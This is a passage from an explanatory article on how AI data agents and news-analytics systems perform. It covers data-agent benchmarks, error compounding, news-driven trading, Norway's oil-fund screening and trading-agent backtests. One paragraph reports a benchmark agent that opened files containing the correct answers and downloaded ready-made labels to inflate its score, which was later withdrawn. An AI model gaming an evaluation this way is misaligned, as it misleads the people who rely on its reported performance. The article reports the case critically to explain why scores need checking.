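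The books and the reviews are in different databases, so the agent then queries each one separately and combines the results in a Python program. The databases may need different query languages. MongoDB, for instance, stores documents instead of tables and has its own query language. The amount of data is also a problem, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. One collection includes 95 megabytes of text about software vulnerabilities, which the agents tried to read and clean. It was the most expensive collection for every agent, and the best of them got only 18% of the questions about it right.

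After retrieving both sets of records, the agent has to match the ones that refer to the same thing, which is called a join. For the books, it can strip the prefixes from bid_123 and bref_123 and compare the numbers. Names are harder to match, and one of the six enterprises needed to recognise "International Business Machines" and "IBM" as the same customer. The agent gets no error message if it misses a match, which leaves data out of the answer, or makes a false one, which merges two customers into one.

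To imitate scanning errors in the benchmark's data on government contracts, the designers swapped characters such as 0 and O, or 1 and I, with a probability of about 10%, separately in each table. Two copies of such a character agree if both or neither changed, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. For an identifier with ten such characters, an exact comparison would find only 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 14% of the true pairs. When Ma and colleagues withheld the hint that described this damage, the agents never discovered the damage. They made fewer tool calls than they had with the hint and returned wrong answers.

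The agent still has to find out which books are in English. The designers had deleted the language column and worked its values into sentences in the "details" column. Agents nearly always extract such values with a regular expression, a pattern such as "four digits in a row" that a program looks for in text. Regular expressions are fast, but they can match things their author didn't foresee. In a collection of cancer data, a search for MALE also matched the end of FEMALE and mislabelled patients' sex. Another pattern, meant to find a book's year of publication, matched part of its ISBN, or catalogue number. Contract amounts were even harder to extract, because the same sum could appear as "1.5M", as words, or as two smaller sums to be added together. An agent can instead have a language model read every entry, which copes better with varied wording but costs more and introduces other errors.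 Only one of the three agents did this, and only for news articles.

The averages for the books are easy to compute, but other calculations require knowledge of the field. To measure how much a share price fluctuates, an analyst has to use prices adjusted for events such as share splits. If a company splits each share into two, the price halves overnight although nobody has lost money, and a program that uses raw prices records a crash. Some of this knowledge is specific to one firm. At one of the six enterprises, a deal was "at risk" if it had less than a 50% chance of success and was due to close within 30 days, or if the customer had billing problems or was using the product less. An agent without this definition can write correct code and still list the wrong deals.

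Finally, the agent returns a list of titles, which would look just as convincing if a pattern had missed half of the English books. All three agents still got 93% of attempts right on the questions about books.

### How often the answer is right

Few collections in the benchmark are that easy. Of its 104 questions, 73% involve mismatched identifiers, 84% require extracting values from free text and 62% require knowledge of the field. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, averaged 57% across the 17 collections. It got the questions about stock indices and local businesses right on every attempt but never answered a patent question correctly. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 52% and 48%, and also failed every patent question.

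To find out why agents fail, Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 196 failed attempts. Among the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, GPT-5 attributed 57% to faulty implementation, meaning that the plan and data were right but the execution was wrong. It attributed 31% to a bad plan and 11% to the wrong choice of data. The exact split is uncertain, because a second model, GPT-5.4, attributed 44% to implementation and 42% to planning, and a human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5 on only 20 of 30 attempts. In all three sets of labels, choosing the wrong data was much rarer than the other two causes. This may be partly because each question came with its own small group of databases, usually two, and a description of their contents, whereas an agent at OpenAI has to choose from 70,000 datasets.

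The 57% applies only to questions with one agreed meaning. If an agent picked the intended reading of a poorly defined question 70% of the time, and then found the right answer 57% of the time, the user would get the right answer in about 40% of cases. The benchmark leaves out open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?", which may not have a right answer. *DAComp*, a benchmark that includes open-ended business problems, uses a language model to grade responses against a list of criteria, and average scores are below 40%. These scores measure how well responses meet the criteria, not how often they are correct, so they aren't comparable with the 57%.

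Scores for newer systems are higher, though most come from different tests. The public leaderboard on EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark* page uses an older version with 54 questions on 12 collections. Torres and Mills (2026), in *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, report a score of 94.67% on that version, which put their system first of 40 entries when they submitted it. The reference agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 55.51%. Before Torres and Mills's system answers questions, it learns the role of each column, for example that buyer_id in one department's data and customer_id in another's both identify customers. This preparation suits a firm whose databases change slowly, but it makes the task easier than answering questions about unfamiliar databases. The score is self-reported, and Torres and Mills work for permute.ai, the company behind the system.

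An earlier submission shows why such scores need checking. In June 2026 a developer who posts as esagduyu (2026) submitted *LabRat (Claude Sonnet 4.6)* with a score of 58.0%. Ruiying Ma, the benchmark's co-author, asked for complete logs because the agent's 95% on questions about news articles looked too good. According to the logs, the agent had opened files containing the correct answers and downloaded ready-made labels for the articles. esagduyu withdrew the 18 affected attempts out of 270, which cut the score on news articles to 15% and the overall score to 50.5%. There is no sign that Torres and Mills's system did anything similar, but a reader should want to see its logs before relying on the 94.67%.

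Two other tests include more recent models. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) put 201 questions to agents that searched the data warehouse of ClickHouse, a database company. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 76.6%. All the data was in one place, so the agents didn't have to combine systems. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) spread the material for 410 tasks over databases, files, long documents and videos. In one task, the agent has to take a rule from a video, benchmark figures from a PDF and daily fund values from a database. An answer counts only if the whole table is right, with no missing or extra rows. The best result was 66.34%, and all six models did worse on tasks that required joins or a mixture of media. Changing only the agent program changed the score by up to 15.36 percentage points. The 57% is therefore probably too low for the best agents of autumn 2026,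 but scattered data still causes many errors.

Older tests gave much higher scores because they were easier, and some of them were also faulty. In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a model turns a question into a single query on a single database. The best systems score 91.2% on one of these, Spider. Ma and colleagues cite a study that found annotation errors (mistakes in the benchmark's own questions or answers) in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow, two widely used sets. When the answer key is wrong, a model can lose points for a correct answer or gain them by repeating the mistake. Some models were also trained on the public test questions. A vendor's score of 90% on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that its product will work on a customer's own databases.

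### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent takes ten steps to answer a question, gets each step right 95% of the time independently of the others, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. It then answers correctly only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. For *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*, the probability of a correct answer is *p*ⁿ. To answer correctly 90% of the time, the agent needs to be about 99% accurate on each of the ten steps.

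GPT-5.5 averaged about 13 tool calls per question and scored 57%, so under this formula about 96% of its calls would have been right. But the formula describes its errors badly. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would be correct 1 − 0.43⁵ ≈ 98.5% of the time, but Ma and colleagues measured 70%. The agent must therefore fail some questions almost every time and get others right almost every time.

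Asking the agent again helps with random slips, such as a mistyped column name, but it doesn't help when the agent makes the same wrong choice on every attempt. If the wrong answers agree, the user may take that as confirmation.

An agent can also check each step as it goes and redo it if something looks wrong. Suppose the check catches a share *d* of errors, never raises a false alarm, and gives the agent one more try that is as reliable as the first. The chance that a step ends up right is then

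*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*) *d p*.

With *p* = 95% and *d* = 80%, this is 98.8%, and the chance of getting all ten steps right rises from 60% to 89%. With *d* = 20%, it rises only to 66%. The benefit depends on how visible the errors are. A query that returns an error message or no rows is easy to catch, but a search for MALE that also counts women is harder to catch because it returns a plausible number.

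Checks can raise false alarms. In one attempt at the benchmark, an agent found the correct answer, then read a hint about damaged identifiers that applied to other questions in the collection. The agent concluded that its answer must be wrong and replaced it with an incorrect one. Longer deliberation can also do harm. Hex, a company that sells data-analysis software, ran 100 tasks on an invented business and found that every model except Claude Fable 5 did worse at high effort settings, which let a model work longer before it answers.

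Running code helps more, because it replaces thousands of small steps with one. The evidence comes from Eon, a company that tests agents on fictional firms with simulated business software, such as Salesforce for customer and sales records, Zendesk for support tickets and Gong for recorded sales calls. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 33 questions about a small financial-technology firm. The models could look up records but could not run programs. On average they were right 92.6% of the time when they only had to select records that met a condition, 39.6% when they had to combine data from different systems, and 3.7% when each look-up depended on the previous one. To add up the length of every recorded call, a model without code must read page after page of records and do the sum itself, and it can misread a number or run out of permitted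 tool calls. A program can do the same sum by looping over the calls.

The models also differed in how they failed. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored highest at 76.8%, gave no wrong answers in 99 attempts. When it failed, it declined to answer or didn't finish. GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 42.4%, gave 41 wrong answers. This difference matters because someone at the firm can look up an answer that a model fails to give, but may act on a wrong one.

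The same team's second paper, *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), measured how code affected models' answers to 27 questions about a larger firm. These questions were "computable", meaning that the question or a company document states every rule needed for the answer. One asks what percentage of customers in each of three size classes have an urgent support ticket still open, so the agent has to join 250 customer records with 3,000 tickets. GPT-6 Astra answered 8 of the 27 correctly without code and 24 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 1 to 22. With code, the four strongest models each answered between 22 and 25 correctly.

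Each model made only one attempt per question, but gains of 16 and 21 answers are too large to be luck. The program with code probably did better because a script can read every relevant record and apply the stated rules consistently without running out of room. However, one bad pattern in the code corrupts every row in the same way. Code also can't supply a rule that the agent hasn't discovered.

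### Facts that the obvious record doesn't show

Some answers depend on a fact that is missing from both the question and the obvious record but can be inferred from other data. Gruenbaum and colleagues give the example of the question of what service credit a customer called Dovewood Analytics is "actually owed" on its current contract, from which month, and for how many months. A service credit is a discount that a customer receives when a company fails to deliver the service it promised.

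The service credit field in the Salesforce contract record contains 0. An agent that checks only this field reports that the customer, Dovewood, is owed nothing. But on a recorded call on 22 August 2024, the salesperson in charge of the account offered a credit of five percentage points for every calendar month of the contract term in which Dovewood had to open an urgent support ticket. She capped the credit at 15% and said it would run from the first such month. She added that this was "not in the contract paperwork yet".

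The agent needs the Zendesk tickets to apply her rule. Dovewood opened eleven, four of them urgent. The urgent tickets date from December 2023 and from March, May and September 2024, all within the contract term of 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024. Four months at five points each would make 20%, so the 15% cap applies. The credit runs from December 2023, the month of the first urgent ticket, to September 2024, when the contract ends, so the correct answer is 15% over ten months. The arithmetic is easy, but an agent has no reason to go through 23 recorded calls unless it suspects that the 0 is wrong.

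Gruenbaum and colleagues wrote eight questions of this type and gave them to 12 agents (six models, each run in one program with code and one without). Every agent tried each question three times. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, getting 18 of 24 attempts right without code and 15 with it. GPT-6 Astra got 13 right without code and 12 with it. None of the other four models got more than 6 right in either program, including Claude Sonnet 5, which had answered 25 of the 27 computable questions.

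| What the agent had to work out | Questions | Correct attempts, all agents |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or reason mentioned on a recorded call | 4 | 54 of 144 |
| The method behind an old sales report | 1 | 12 of 36 |
| Which of two sales systems has the amount the firm relies on | 1 | 7 of 36 |
| Which of several renewal offers a customer signed | 1 | 1 of 36 |
| Which of two engineering plans is still in use | 1 | 0 of 36 |

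The two hardest questions required the agent to pick one of several similar records. For example, a customer had received three renewal offers, and only one offer's price was still valid on the day the customer signed. The agents were right once in 72 attempts at these questions. (The paper's abstract gives 1 in 84, but 12 agents tried each of the two questions three times, which makes 72.) Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents seldom choose the wrong data. Agents can apparently find the right table when only one fits the question, but they do much worse when several records fit and only a date distinguishes them.

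The strongest agents also did the least work on these two questions. The four that ran on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 7 to 17 tool calls on them, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six questions, and never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest that the agents found a plausible value in the first record they read and stopped, but cannot confirm this because they did not save the agents' answers. If they are right, the number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to how hard a question is, and agents will make the most errors where nothing prompts them to look further.

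These results have several limitations. They come from one generated company, and each agent made only 24 attempts, so most differences between agents could be due to chance. Gruenbaum and colleagues work for Eon, which develops the benchmark. Nobody has tested how well people would do with the same records. The clues are also somewhat artificial, because a program added the salesperson's offer to the end of a call about something else, in the same words it uses for every generated company.

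Some of the answers are also open to dispute. A finance director might say that Dovewood is owed nothing until someone signs the paperwork, which would make 0 correct and the offer a matter for negotiation, but the benchmark would mark 0 wrong. The question's wording does help the agents a little, because "actually owed" suggests that the obvious figure is mistaken. A manager who trusted the contract record would leave out "actually", and the agent would have even less reason to listen to the calls.

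Gruenbaum and colleagues propose that firms write down for their agents the facts a new employee learns in the first few weeks, such as which sales system to trust, when the engineering plan changed and how the sales report calculates its totals. They have not yet measured how much a written list would help, though OpenAI's agent already stores users' corrections for a similar purpose. Such a list should work best for facts that stay true for months. It would have included the offer to Dovewood only if the salesperson had remembered to add it, and she had not updated the contract.

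## Turning a news feed into a decision

A data agent usually starts work when someone asks a question. With a news feed, the question stays the same and the data keep changing. A fund might want to know, all day long, whether any new story is a reason to sell a share it owns. To answer this, a program collects each story and records the time, discards duplicates, works out which companies the story concerns, classifies the event, judges how new and relevant the story is, estimates what it means for the organisation, and chooses an action. As with a data agent, a mistake at any stage can spoil the result.

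### One press release, stage by stage

On the morning of 23 May 2012, the software company SPS Commerce announced that NetSuite, another software company, had named it partner of the year. This was mildly good news for SPS Commerce and hardly mattered to NetSuite's shareholders. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) describes what happened when software from RavenPack, a news analytics company, processed the press release. The software rated the release 96 out of 100 for relevance to NetSuite and classified its tone as positive. NetSuite's share price moved at once, and part of the movement reversed after about 30 seconds.

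RavenPack took its stories from one source, the Dow Jones Newswire, and sent its scores to customers about 0.3 seconds after each story appeared. A language model can also read a local newspaper in Vietnamese or a court's website, where the date may be missing or may show only when someone last edited the page. If a page about a bribery case from 2019 carries today's date, the fund will sell because of a scandal that investors have known about for years, even if every later stage works perfectly. Wrong times also distort tests of trading rules on past data.

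Duplicates arise partly because news agencies often send a headline first and the full story later. On 7 January 2010, Dow Jones sent the headline "Internet Cap Grp Repurchased 400,000 Shrs In Qtr Ended Dec 31" with a note that more would follow. A program that treats the headline and the full story as two events may buy the shares twice. Older programs compared the wording of stories or the time between them. In their analysis, von Beschwitz and colleagues dropped any article that appeared within 15 minutes of another about the same company. This rule is simple, but it also removes a report of a second event ten minutes after the first. A language model can recognise that a Portuguese story and an English one describe the same factory fire, although they share almost no words. It is harder to detect that ten stories, each with a few details of its own, all go back to one anonymous claim.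 A system that misses this may count ten sources instead of one, which is most harmful if someone planted the claim.

Older software linked a story to a company by looking for names, share codes and abbreviations from a list. The RavenPack version in use in 2010 did not connect "Internet Cap Grp" with Internet Capital Group, probably because of the abbreviation, and the share price did not respond for about 30 seconds. A language model would probably have understood the abbreviation from the context, but it can still confuse two firms with the same name, or a subsidiary with a former owner, and the fund then sells the wrong company's shares. People make such mistakes too. In their comment on the NetSuite example, von Beschwitz and colleagues call the company that won the award "Suite Cloud", which is part of the name of NetSuite's network for outside developers.

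The next stage is to classify the event. The simplest older method counted favourable and unfavourable words. It would have rated the SPS Commerce press release as favourable because the release contains "honored", "distinguished" and "congratulate". RavenPack's software was also designed to identify the type of event and the company's part in it, so that a buyer and the firm it buys get different labels. Even the newest version in the study could do this for only 35% of the relevant articles. With a language model, an organisation can describe a category in ordinary words, such as "possible forced labour at a supplier", without anyone having to write patterns for it. But a model that summarises the story may drop the word "alleged", and anyone who reads only the summary will then take an accusation for an established fact.

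The story got a relevance score of 96 because RavenPack gave a company between 90 and 100 if its name was in the headline and the software could not identify the type of event. RavenPack advised customers to ignore scores below 90, so the story passed this filter. A later version gave it 20, about the same as a bank gets for advising on another firm's takeover. A language model can identify who received the award and avoid this mistake. Novelty is harder to judge because it depends on what investors already know. If a company disclosed a lawsuit in last year's annual report and the model does not have that report, a newspaper story about the lawsuit looks like news.

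RavenPack sent every customer the same scores, but the same story can mean different things to different organisations. In April 2009 the American bank Associated Banc-Corp reported earnings of 28 cents per share, up from 11 cents in the previous quarter. RavenPack's later version labelled this as positive earnings news. In the same press release, the bank cut its quarterly dividend to five cents to preserve capital. A company with money on deposit there might have found the cut reassuring, while a pension fund that relied on the dividend would not. A language model can compare each story with a description of the organisation's position, but errors in that description can lead to bad recommendations. If the list of holdings is a day old, the model may recommend selling shares that the fund no longer owns.

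Older trading programs then applied their fixed thresholds for relevance and tone. A language model has more options, such as waiting, looking for a second source or asking a person. As with an unclear instruction, the choice should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Delay can also spoil a fund's correct decision to sell, because the price may already have fallen by the time the order arrives.

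Early mistakes are the hardest to repair because later stages usually receive only the results of earlier ones. Once a program has reduced the press release to "NetSuite, relevance 96, positive", no later step can detect that the award went to SPS Commerce. A language model could detect this by rereading the full text before acting, but developers often split a job into small tasks, as Uber did with its query writer. If each task passes on only a short summary, later tasks again can't detect the mistake.

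### How misread articles moved share prices

The effect of news analytics on prices is hard to measure, because a share that rises after a favourable score might have risen anyway as traders responded to the news itself. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found a way to separate the two effects. RavenPack launched its fast service in April 2009, released improved versions in 2011 and 2012, and ran each version on old articles going back to 2004. The economists therefore had both the score customers saw at the time and the score the improved software later gave the same article. They treated the later score as the better guide to what the article was about.

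They first looked at articles that were relevant according to the improved software. After the launch there were 321,912 pairs of an article and a company. RavenPack had flagged 314,570 of them as relevant at the time and missed the other 7,342. If traders were using the scores, prices should have reacted faster to the flagged articles. The economists measured speed as

*S* = |*R*₁| / (|*R*₁| + |*R*₂|),

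where *R*₁ is the change in price from one second before the article to five seconds after it, and *R*₂ is the change from then until two minutes after the article. If a price rises by 0.2% in the first few seconds and by another 0.6% afterwards, *S* is 25%. Five seconds is enough for a program to trade, but too short for a person to read an article and act on it.

*S* averaged 13.2% and was 1.3 percentage points (about 10%) higher for flagged articles than for missed ones. The share of trading in the first five seconds was also higher, by about 9%. These comparisons allow for differences between companies, dates and types of news. The best evidence that the scores caused the difference is that prices reacted equally fast to both groups of articles in the years before the launch, when no customer could see the scores.

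The economists then turned to articles like the NetSuite press release, which RavenPack had wrongly flagged as highly relevant. They compared these with articles of the same kind from before the launch, rather than with irrelevant articles, because many wrongly flagged articles did have some bearing on the company. After the launch, the price moved an extra 0.56 basis points in the direction of the article's tone within five seconds. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so on a $45 share this is about a quarter of a cent.

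A chart in the paper shows prices starting to return after about 30 seconds, when fast human readers could have understood the article, with most of the movement gone after two minutes. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than for the initial movement. The estimated correction was about as large as the error, but with only 20,588 wrongly flagged articles from before and after the launch, it could have been due to chance. In 2015 the economists compared these movements to miniature "flash crashes", which are sudden falls that quickly reverse. In the journal version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) call them "small price distortions that are corrected quickly", which better describes an average movement of a quarter of a cent, though that average can still hide a few costly mistakes.

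The software also made trading more expensive for a few seconds. After a correctly flagged article, the gap between the prices at which people could buy and sell widened more than after a missed one. The economists attribute this to traders without the software becoming wary of dealing with those who had it. The effect on prices was greatest for press releases, though the reason is less clear. In an earlier version of the paper, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018) suggest that press releases are timelier and easier for a program to interpret. In the 2020 version, they attribute the effect to the software's ability to filter out a company's positive spin.

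RavenPack's customers also seem to have checked how reliable the scores were. In industries where the tone of articles had predicted prices well over the previous six months, the scores had a stronger effect on prices. Traders could learn this way because they could compare a score with the price two minutes later, thousands of times a month, whereas someone who screens companies for corruption may wait years to find out whether a warning was right.

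### How Norway's sovereign wealth fund screens new holdings

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of Norway's central bank, manages the country's oil fund. According to the news channel CNA, the fund is worth $2.2 trillion and owns shares in about 7,200 companies. It buys shares in most companies that enter an index set by the finance ministry, so it regularly invests in small firms in distant markets. NBIM's staff may know little about these firms.

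In June 2021 NBIM began to assess companies before they entered the index. By December, according to IR Impact's *Norway oil fund* (2021), it had assessed 442 and decided not to invest in nine of them. NBIM cited risks from poor management of pollution and human rights but did not name the companies. It still screens companies four times a year, when the index provider announces which ones will join.

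A spokesperson quoted by TradeArabia said that the fund's team for environmental, social and governance risks began using Anthropic's Claude, a language model, in its daily work in November 2024. According to NBIM's *Responsible investment 2025*, the fund has used language models since 2025 to screen every company on the day it enters the equity portfolio. The model scans public information about the company for signs of problems such as forced labour, corruption and fraud. If it finds any, it searches further and writes a summary. Staff receive daily assessments of the previous day's investments, so a warning arrives within 24 hours of the purchase. They review the information, judge whether the problem could affect the company's value, and decide what to do.

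The first-day screening happens after the fund has bought the shares, so if it finds a serious problem, the fund may have to sell them, whereas pre-screening lets it avoid the purchase. Depending on how serious the risk is, NBIM can also talk to the company, pass the information to colleagues or an independent ethics council, or do nothing. In 2025, NBIM started or continued such talks with 73 companies because of its risk monitoring as a whole.

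NBIM considers the models most useful for assessing smaller companies in emerging markets. A scandal there may appear only in a small local-language newspaper, and the commercial databases that investors buy may not include it. Older software needed someone to add the newspaper to its sources before it could collect the story, and to write word lists for the language before it could interpret it. A language model needs neither, provided that the story is online and the model reads the language well.

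NBIM says that "in multiple instances" it sold holdings flagged in this way "before the broader market reacted to the risks". This is plausible, because investors elsewhere may take weeks to notice a story in a small local paper. But it is the fund's own claim, as are its statements about the 24 hours and the staff review, and the press repeated these claims without independent evidence. NBIM does not name the companies it sold or say how many there were, when it sold them or how far their prices later fell. Its account of the screening also does not give the number of flags, false alarms or missed problems.

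The figures that NBIM does publish cover its four established monitoring processes:

| Process in 2025 | Companies analysed | Sold or not bought |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-screening of companies entering the index | 423 | 17 |
| Quarterly monitoring | 695 | 1 |
| Daily monitoring of news about incidents | 200 | 18 |
| Closer studies of particular risks | 281 | 22 |

First-day screening has no row of its own, so a reader can't tell how many of the 58 decisions began with a warning from a language model. The fund declined to buy 2% of pre-screened companies in 2021 and 4% in 2025. This does not show that the newer tools find more, because the companies differed and the fund may have changed its standards.

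The financial results don't settle the matter either. NBIM calculates that its decisions to avoid companies because of such risks reduced the return on its shares by 0.04 percentage points in 2025, but have added 0.68 points in total since 2012, or about 12 billion kroner. Both figures include decisions made for many reasons, most of them before the fund had language models. NBIM also describes two successes, selling a steel producer in 2018 and declining to buy a food-related company in 2024, but both decisions predate the first-day screening. The steel producer's shares kept pace with the market for several years, at times doing slightly better, before they fell behind, so after two years the sale would have looked like a false alarm.

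NBIM reversed 14 earlier decisions in 2025. The fund reverses a decision when a company improves, even if the original concern was justified, so the 14 reversals also aren't a count of false alarms. Missed problems are harder still to count, because the fund learns of one only if the facts come out later. The fund acknowledges in *Sustainability due diligence* that limited information can make it hard to identify the harm companies do.

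The right response to a flag also depends on the fund's rules, so identical flags about the same factory could correctly lead to different decisions before and after a rule change. NBIM treats a possible link to forced labour as a financial risk, and sells only if it expects the problem to affect returns. Until November 2025, the central bank's board could also exclude companies on ethical grounds, usually on the advice of the ethics council. The finance ministry then suspended new exclusions while a committee reviewed the system. NHH Bulletin's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that the committee has recommended giving the central bank more responsibility for following up companies in the portfolio.

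### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose a system screens 1,000 companies, of which 20 (2%) have a serious problem. It finds 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These numbers are invented and do not describe the Norwegian fund.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 18 | 2 | 20 |
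| No serious problem | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are right. In general, if a share *b* of companies have a problem (the base rate), the system finds a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of flags that are right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Finding more of the real problems barely improves this figure. If the system found all 20, 29% of its flags would be right. If it still found 18 but wrongly flagged only 1% of sound companies, about 65% would be right. The wording of the instructions affects both rates. A model told to report any "potential link" to forced labour may flag a company because a supplier's supplier once faced an accusation. A model given a narrower instruction avoids that flag but may miss a company that hides its involvement behind several layers of suppliers.

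A system that is wrong in 73% of its warnings can still be useful. Instead of investigating 1,000 companies to find 20 problems, staff can investigate the 67 it flags and find 18 of the problems if they recognise every real one. At two hours per company, that takes 134 hours instead of 2,000. The result is much worse if the organisation acts on every flag without review, because it drops 49 sound companies.

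Acting on every flag saves money if the loss avoided by dropping a bad company is more than 49/18, or about 2.7, times the cost of dropping a sound one. An investor who sells a small holding by mistake can buy the shares back and may lose little beyond trading costs, but a manufacturer that uses the same system to screen suppliers may have to stop production if it drops a sound supplier.

The example also shows that a list of successes is not enough to judge a system. An organisation with these results could truthfully report that it had identified 18 serious problems, some before anyone else noticed. It could report the same 18 if the system had raised 500 false alarms or missed 100 other problems. An outsider would also need to know the total number of flags and what became of each one.

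Measuring the misses takes more work, because nobody normally investigates companies that the system has not flagged. In the example, only two of the 933 unflagged companies have a problem. If staff investigated 100 of the 933 at random, they would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two. An easier test is to run the system on companies whose scandals have since become public, using only the stories available beforehand. For a language model, this works only if the scandals came out after its training ended, because otherwise it may have learned about them in training.

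## Telling a good decision from a lucky one

An organisation can't tell from results alone whether its AI system makes good decisions, because results depend on luck as well as judgement. Correct answers, good decisions and good outcomes can each occur without the other two. An answer is correct if it matches the facts. A decision is good if it was sound given the information the decider had at the time. An outcome is good if things turned out well.

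Suppose a customer is worth $1,000 to a firm and has a 50% chance of leaving. A visit from an account manager costs $200 and would cut that chance to 20%. On average, the visit gains the firm 0.3 × $1,000 − $200 = $100, so an agent that books it makes a good decision, even though one in five such customers still leaves. Now suppose the agent confuses two customers with the same name and sends the manager to one who was never going to leave. The customer stays, which looks like a success, but the agent's answer was wrong and the firm wasted $200.

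### Why business results are hard to interpret

A firm rarely sees what would have happened if it had decided differently. If it sends account managers to 100 customers like the first one, about 80 will stay, but about 50 of those would have stayed without a visit. The visits therefore saved about 30 customers, although a sales report could count all 80 as saved. The firm can't tell from its records which of the 80 it would have lost without a visit.

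Feedback is also slow. Norway's sovereign wealth fund sold its shares in a steel producer in 2018, and those shares fell behind the market only several years later. An organisation that waits that long to judge its agent will probably have replaced the underlying language model several times.

Many important decisions are too rare for averages to mean much. Suppose half of a firm's product launches succeed, and an agent's advice would raise this to 60%. The firm would need about 194 launches to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test, which would take about 19 years at ten launches a year.

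Trading has fewer of these problems, though people can still easily mistake luck for skill. Anyone can look up the price of the shares an agent did not buy, the results arrive within days, and an agent can make hundreds of decisions a year.

### What can make a trading agent look skilled

Developers usually test trading agents with a backtest, a program that replays past prices and news and lets the agent trade as if they were current. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a backtest to separate skill from look-ahead, memory, exposure and chance, which can also produce a good result.

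Look-ahead is the error of testing a decision rule with information that did not exist when the decision would have been made. US stock exchanges close at 4 p.m. in New York, and companies often publish their earnings just afterwards. If a backtest matches headlines to prices by date, it pairs a 4:05 p.m. headline with that day's closing price. The simulated trade then buys at a price from before the news, and the backtest counts the whole price reaction as profit.

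Wang measured this error by testing a rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports good earnings or a better outlook, and sells short after a bad one. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade on data from 2026 when Wang matched headlines by date and traded at the close. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when each headline appeared only at its publication time and trades took place at the next opening price. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close, which earned 103.0 basis points per trade in the faulty test and lost 8.3 in the correct one.

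A check for such errors can miss some of them. Wang's software replays an agent's recorded replies on a market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw before that day changes, the test has leaked information from the future. When Wang planted 48 leaks, the check missed 12 because it examined fixed days on which the agent did not trade. It caught all 48 once it examined the days on which the agent traded.

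A language model can also reproduce outcomes from the test period that were in its training data. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without supplying any data. Its answers gave the right direction 75% of the time, while always choosing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual movements was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. For periods after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could have been due to chance.

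To limit the use of such memories, Wang ran most tests both with real names and with companies and dates disguised. Surprisingly, the memories did not seem to help. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better when it was given the real names, and the main difference among agents given them was that they held more shares. The memories might still help on a different task.

Exposure is the part of a return that an investor earns by holding a kind of asset, and alpha is the part left over, which may reflect skill. If the market rises by 20%, someone who puts half their money into a fund that tracks it and keeps the rest in cash earns about 10% without making a single clever choice. To separate the two parts, Wang fitted each agent's daily returns to the equation

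*r* − *f* = *α* + *β*₁*M* + *β*₂*S* + *β*₃*G* + *β*₄*W* + *ε*.

Here *r* is the agent's return and *f* is the return on short-term government debt. *M* is the market's return minus *f*, and *S*, *G* and *W* are the extra returns on small companies, growth companies and recent winners. The *β*s are the agent's exposures, *α* is its alpha, and *ε* is the daily variation the equation doesn't explain.

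Even the choice of companies can be mistaken for skill. An equal investment in each of the 56 companies in Wang's test would have gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The 56 are among today's largest companies, so someone choosing them in 2020 would have needed to know which firms would do well.

Chance also has a large effect, partly because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna with the same random setting but slightly different code gained 1.5% and 16.1%. SPY gained 12.1% over that period, so an investor who saw only one of these runs could have concluded that the agent beat the market or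 that it fell far behind.

### How the agents did once the test was fair

Wang tested six models in 91 runs. Each run covered a rising market in 2026, the falling market of 2022, or the crash and recovery of 2020. An agent started with $100,000. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, indicators and recent headlines for the 56 companies and replied with orders. The program filled the orders at the next day's opening price and deducted costs.

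In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return, and none of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The lack of significance is weak evidence about any single agent. One run's alpha has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so even an agent with a true alpha of 5% would usually go undetected. The average alpha over all the runs is better evidence, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Any positive alpha shared by all the agents is therefore probably very small, though one good agent could still be hidden in the average.

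Judged on returns alone, the models would have looked better. In 2022 SPY lost 18.6%, and all six models on average lost less than that or made a small gain, because they kept much of their money out of shares. In 2020 the same caution hurt their returns. The agents had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February and 14% when it reached its low in March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had raised that to 42%. A simple rule that follows price trends gained 67.4% that year, more than any of the agents.

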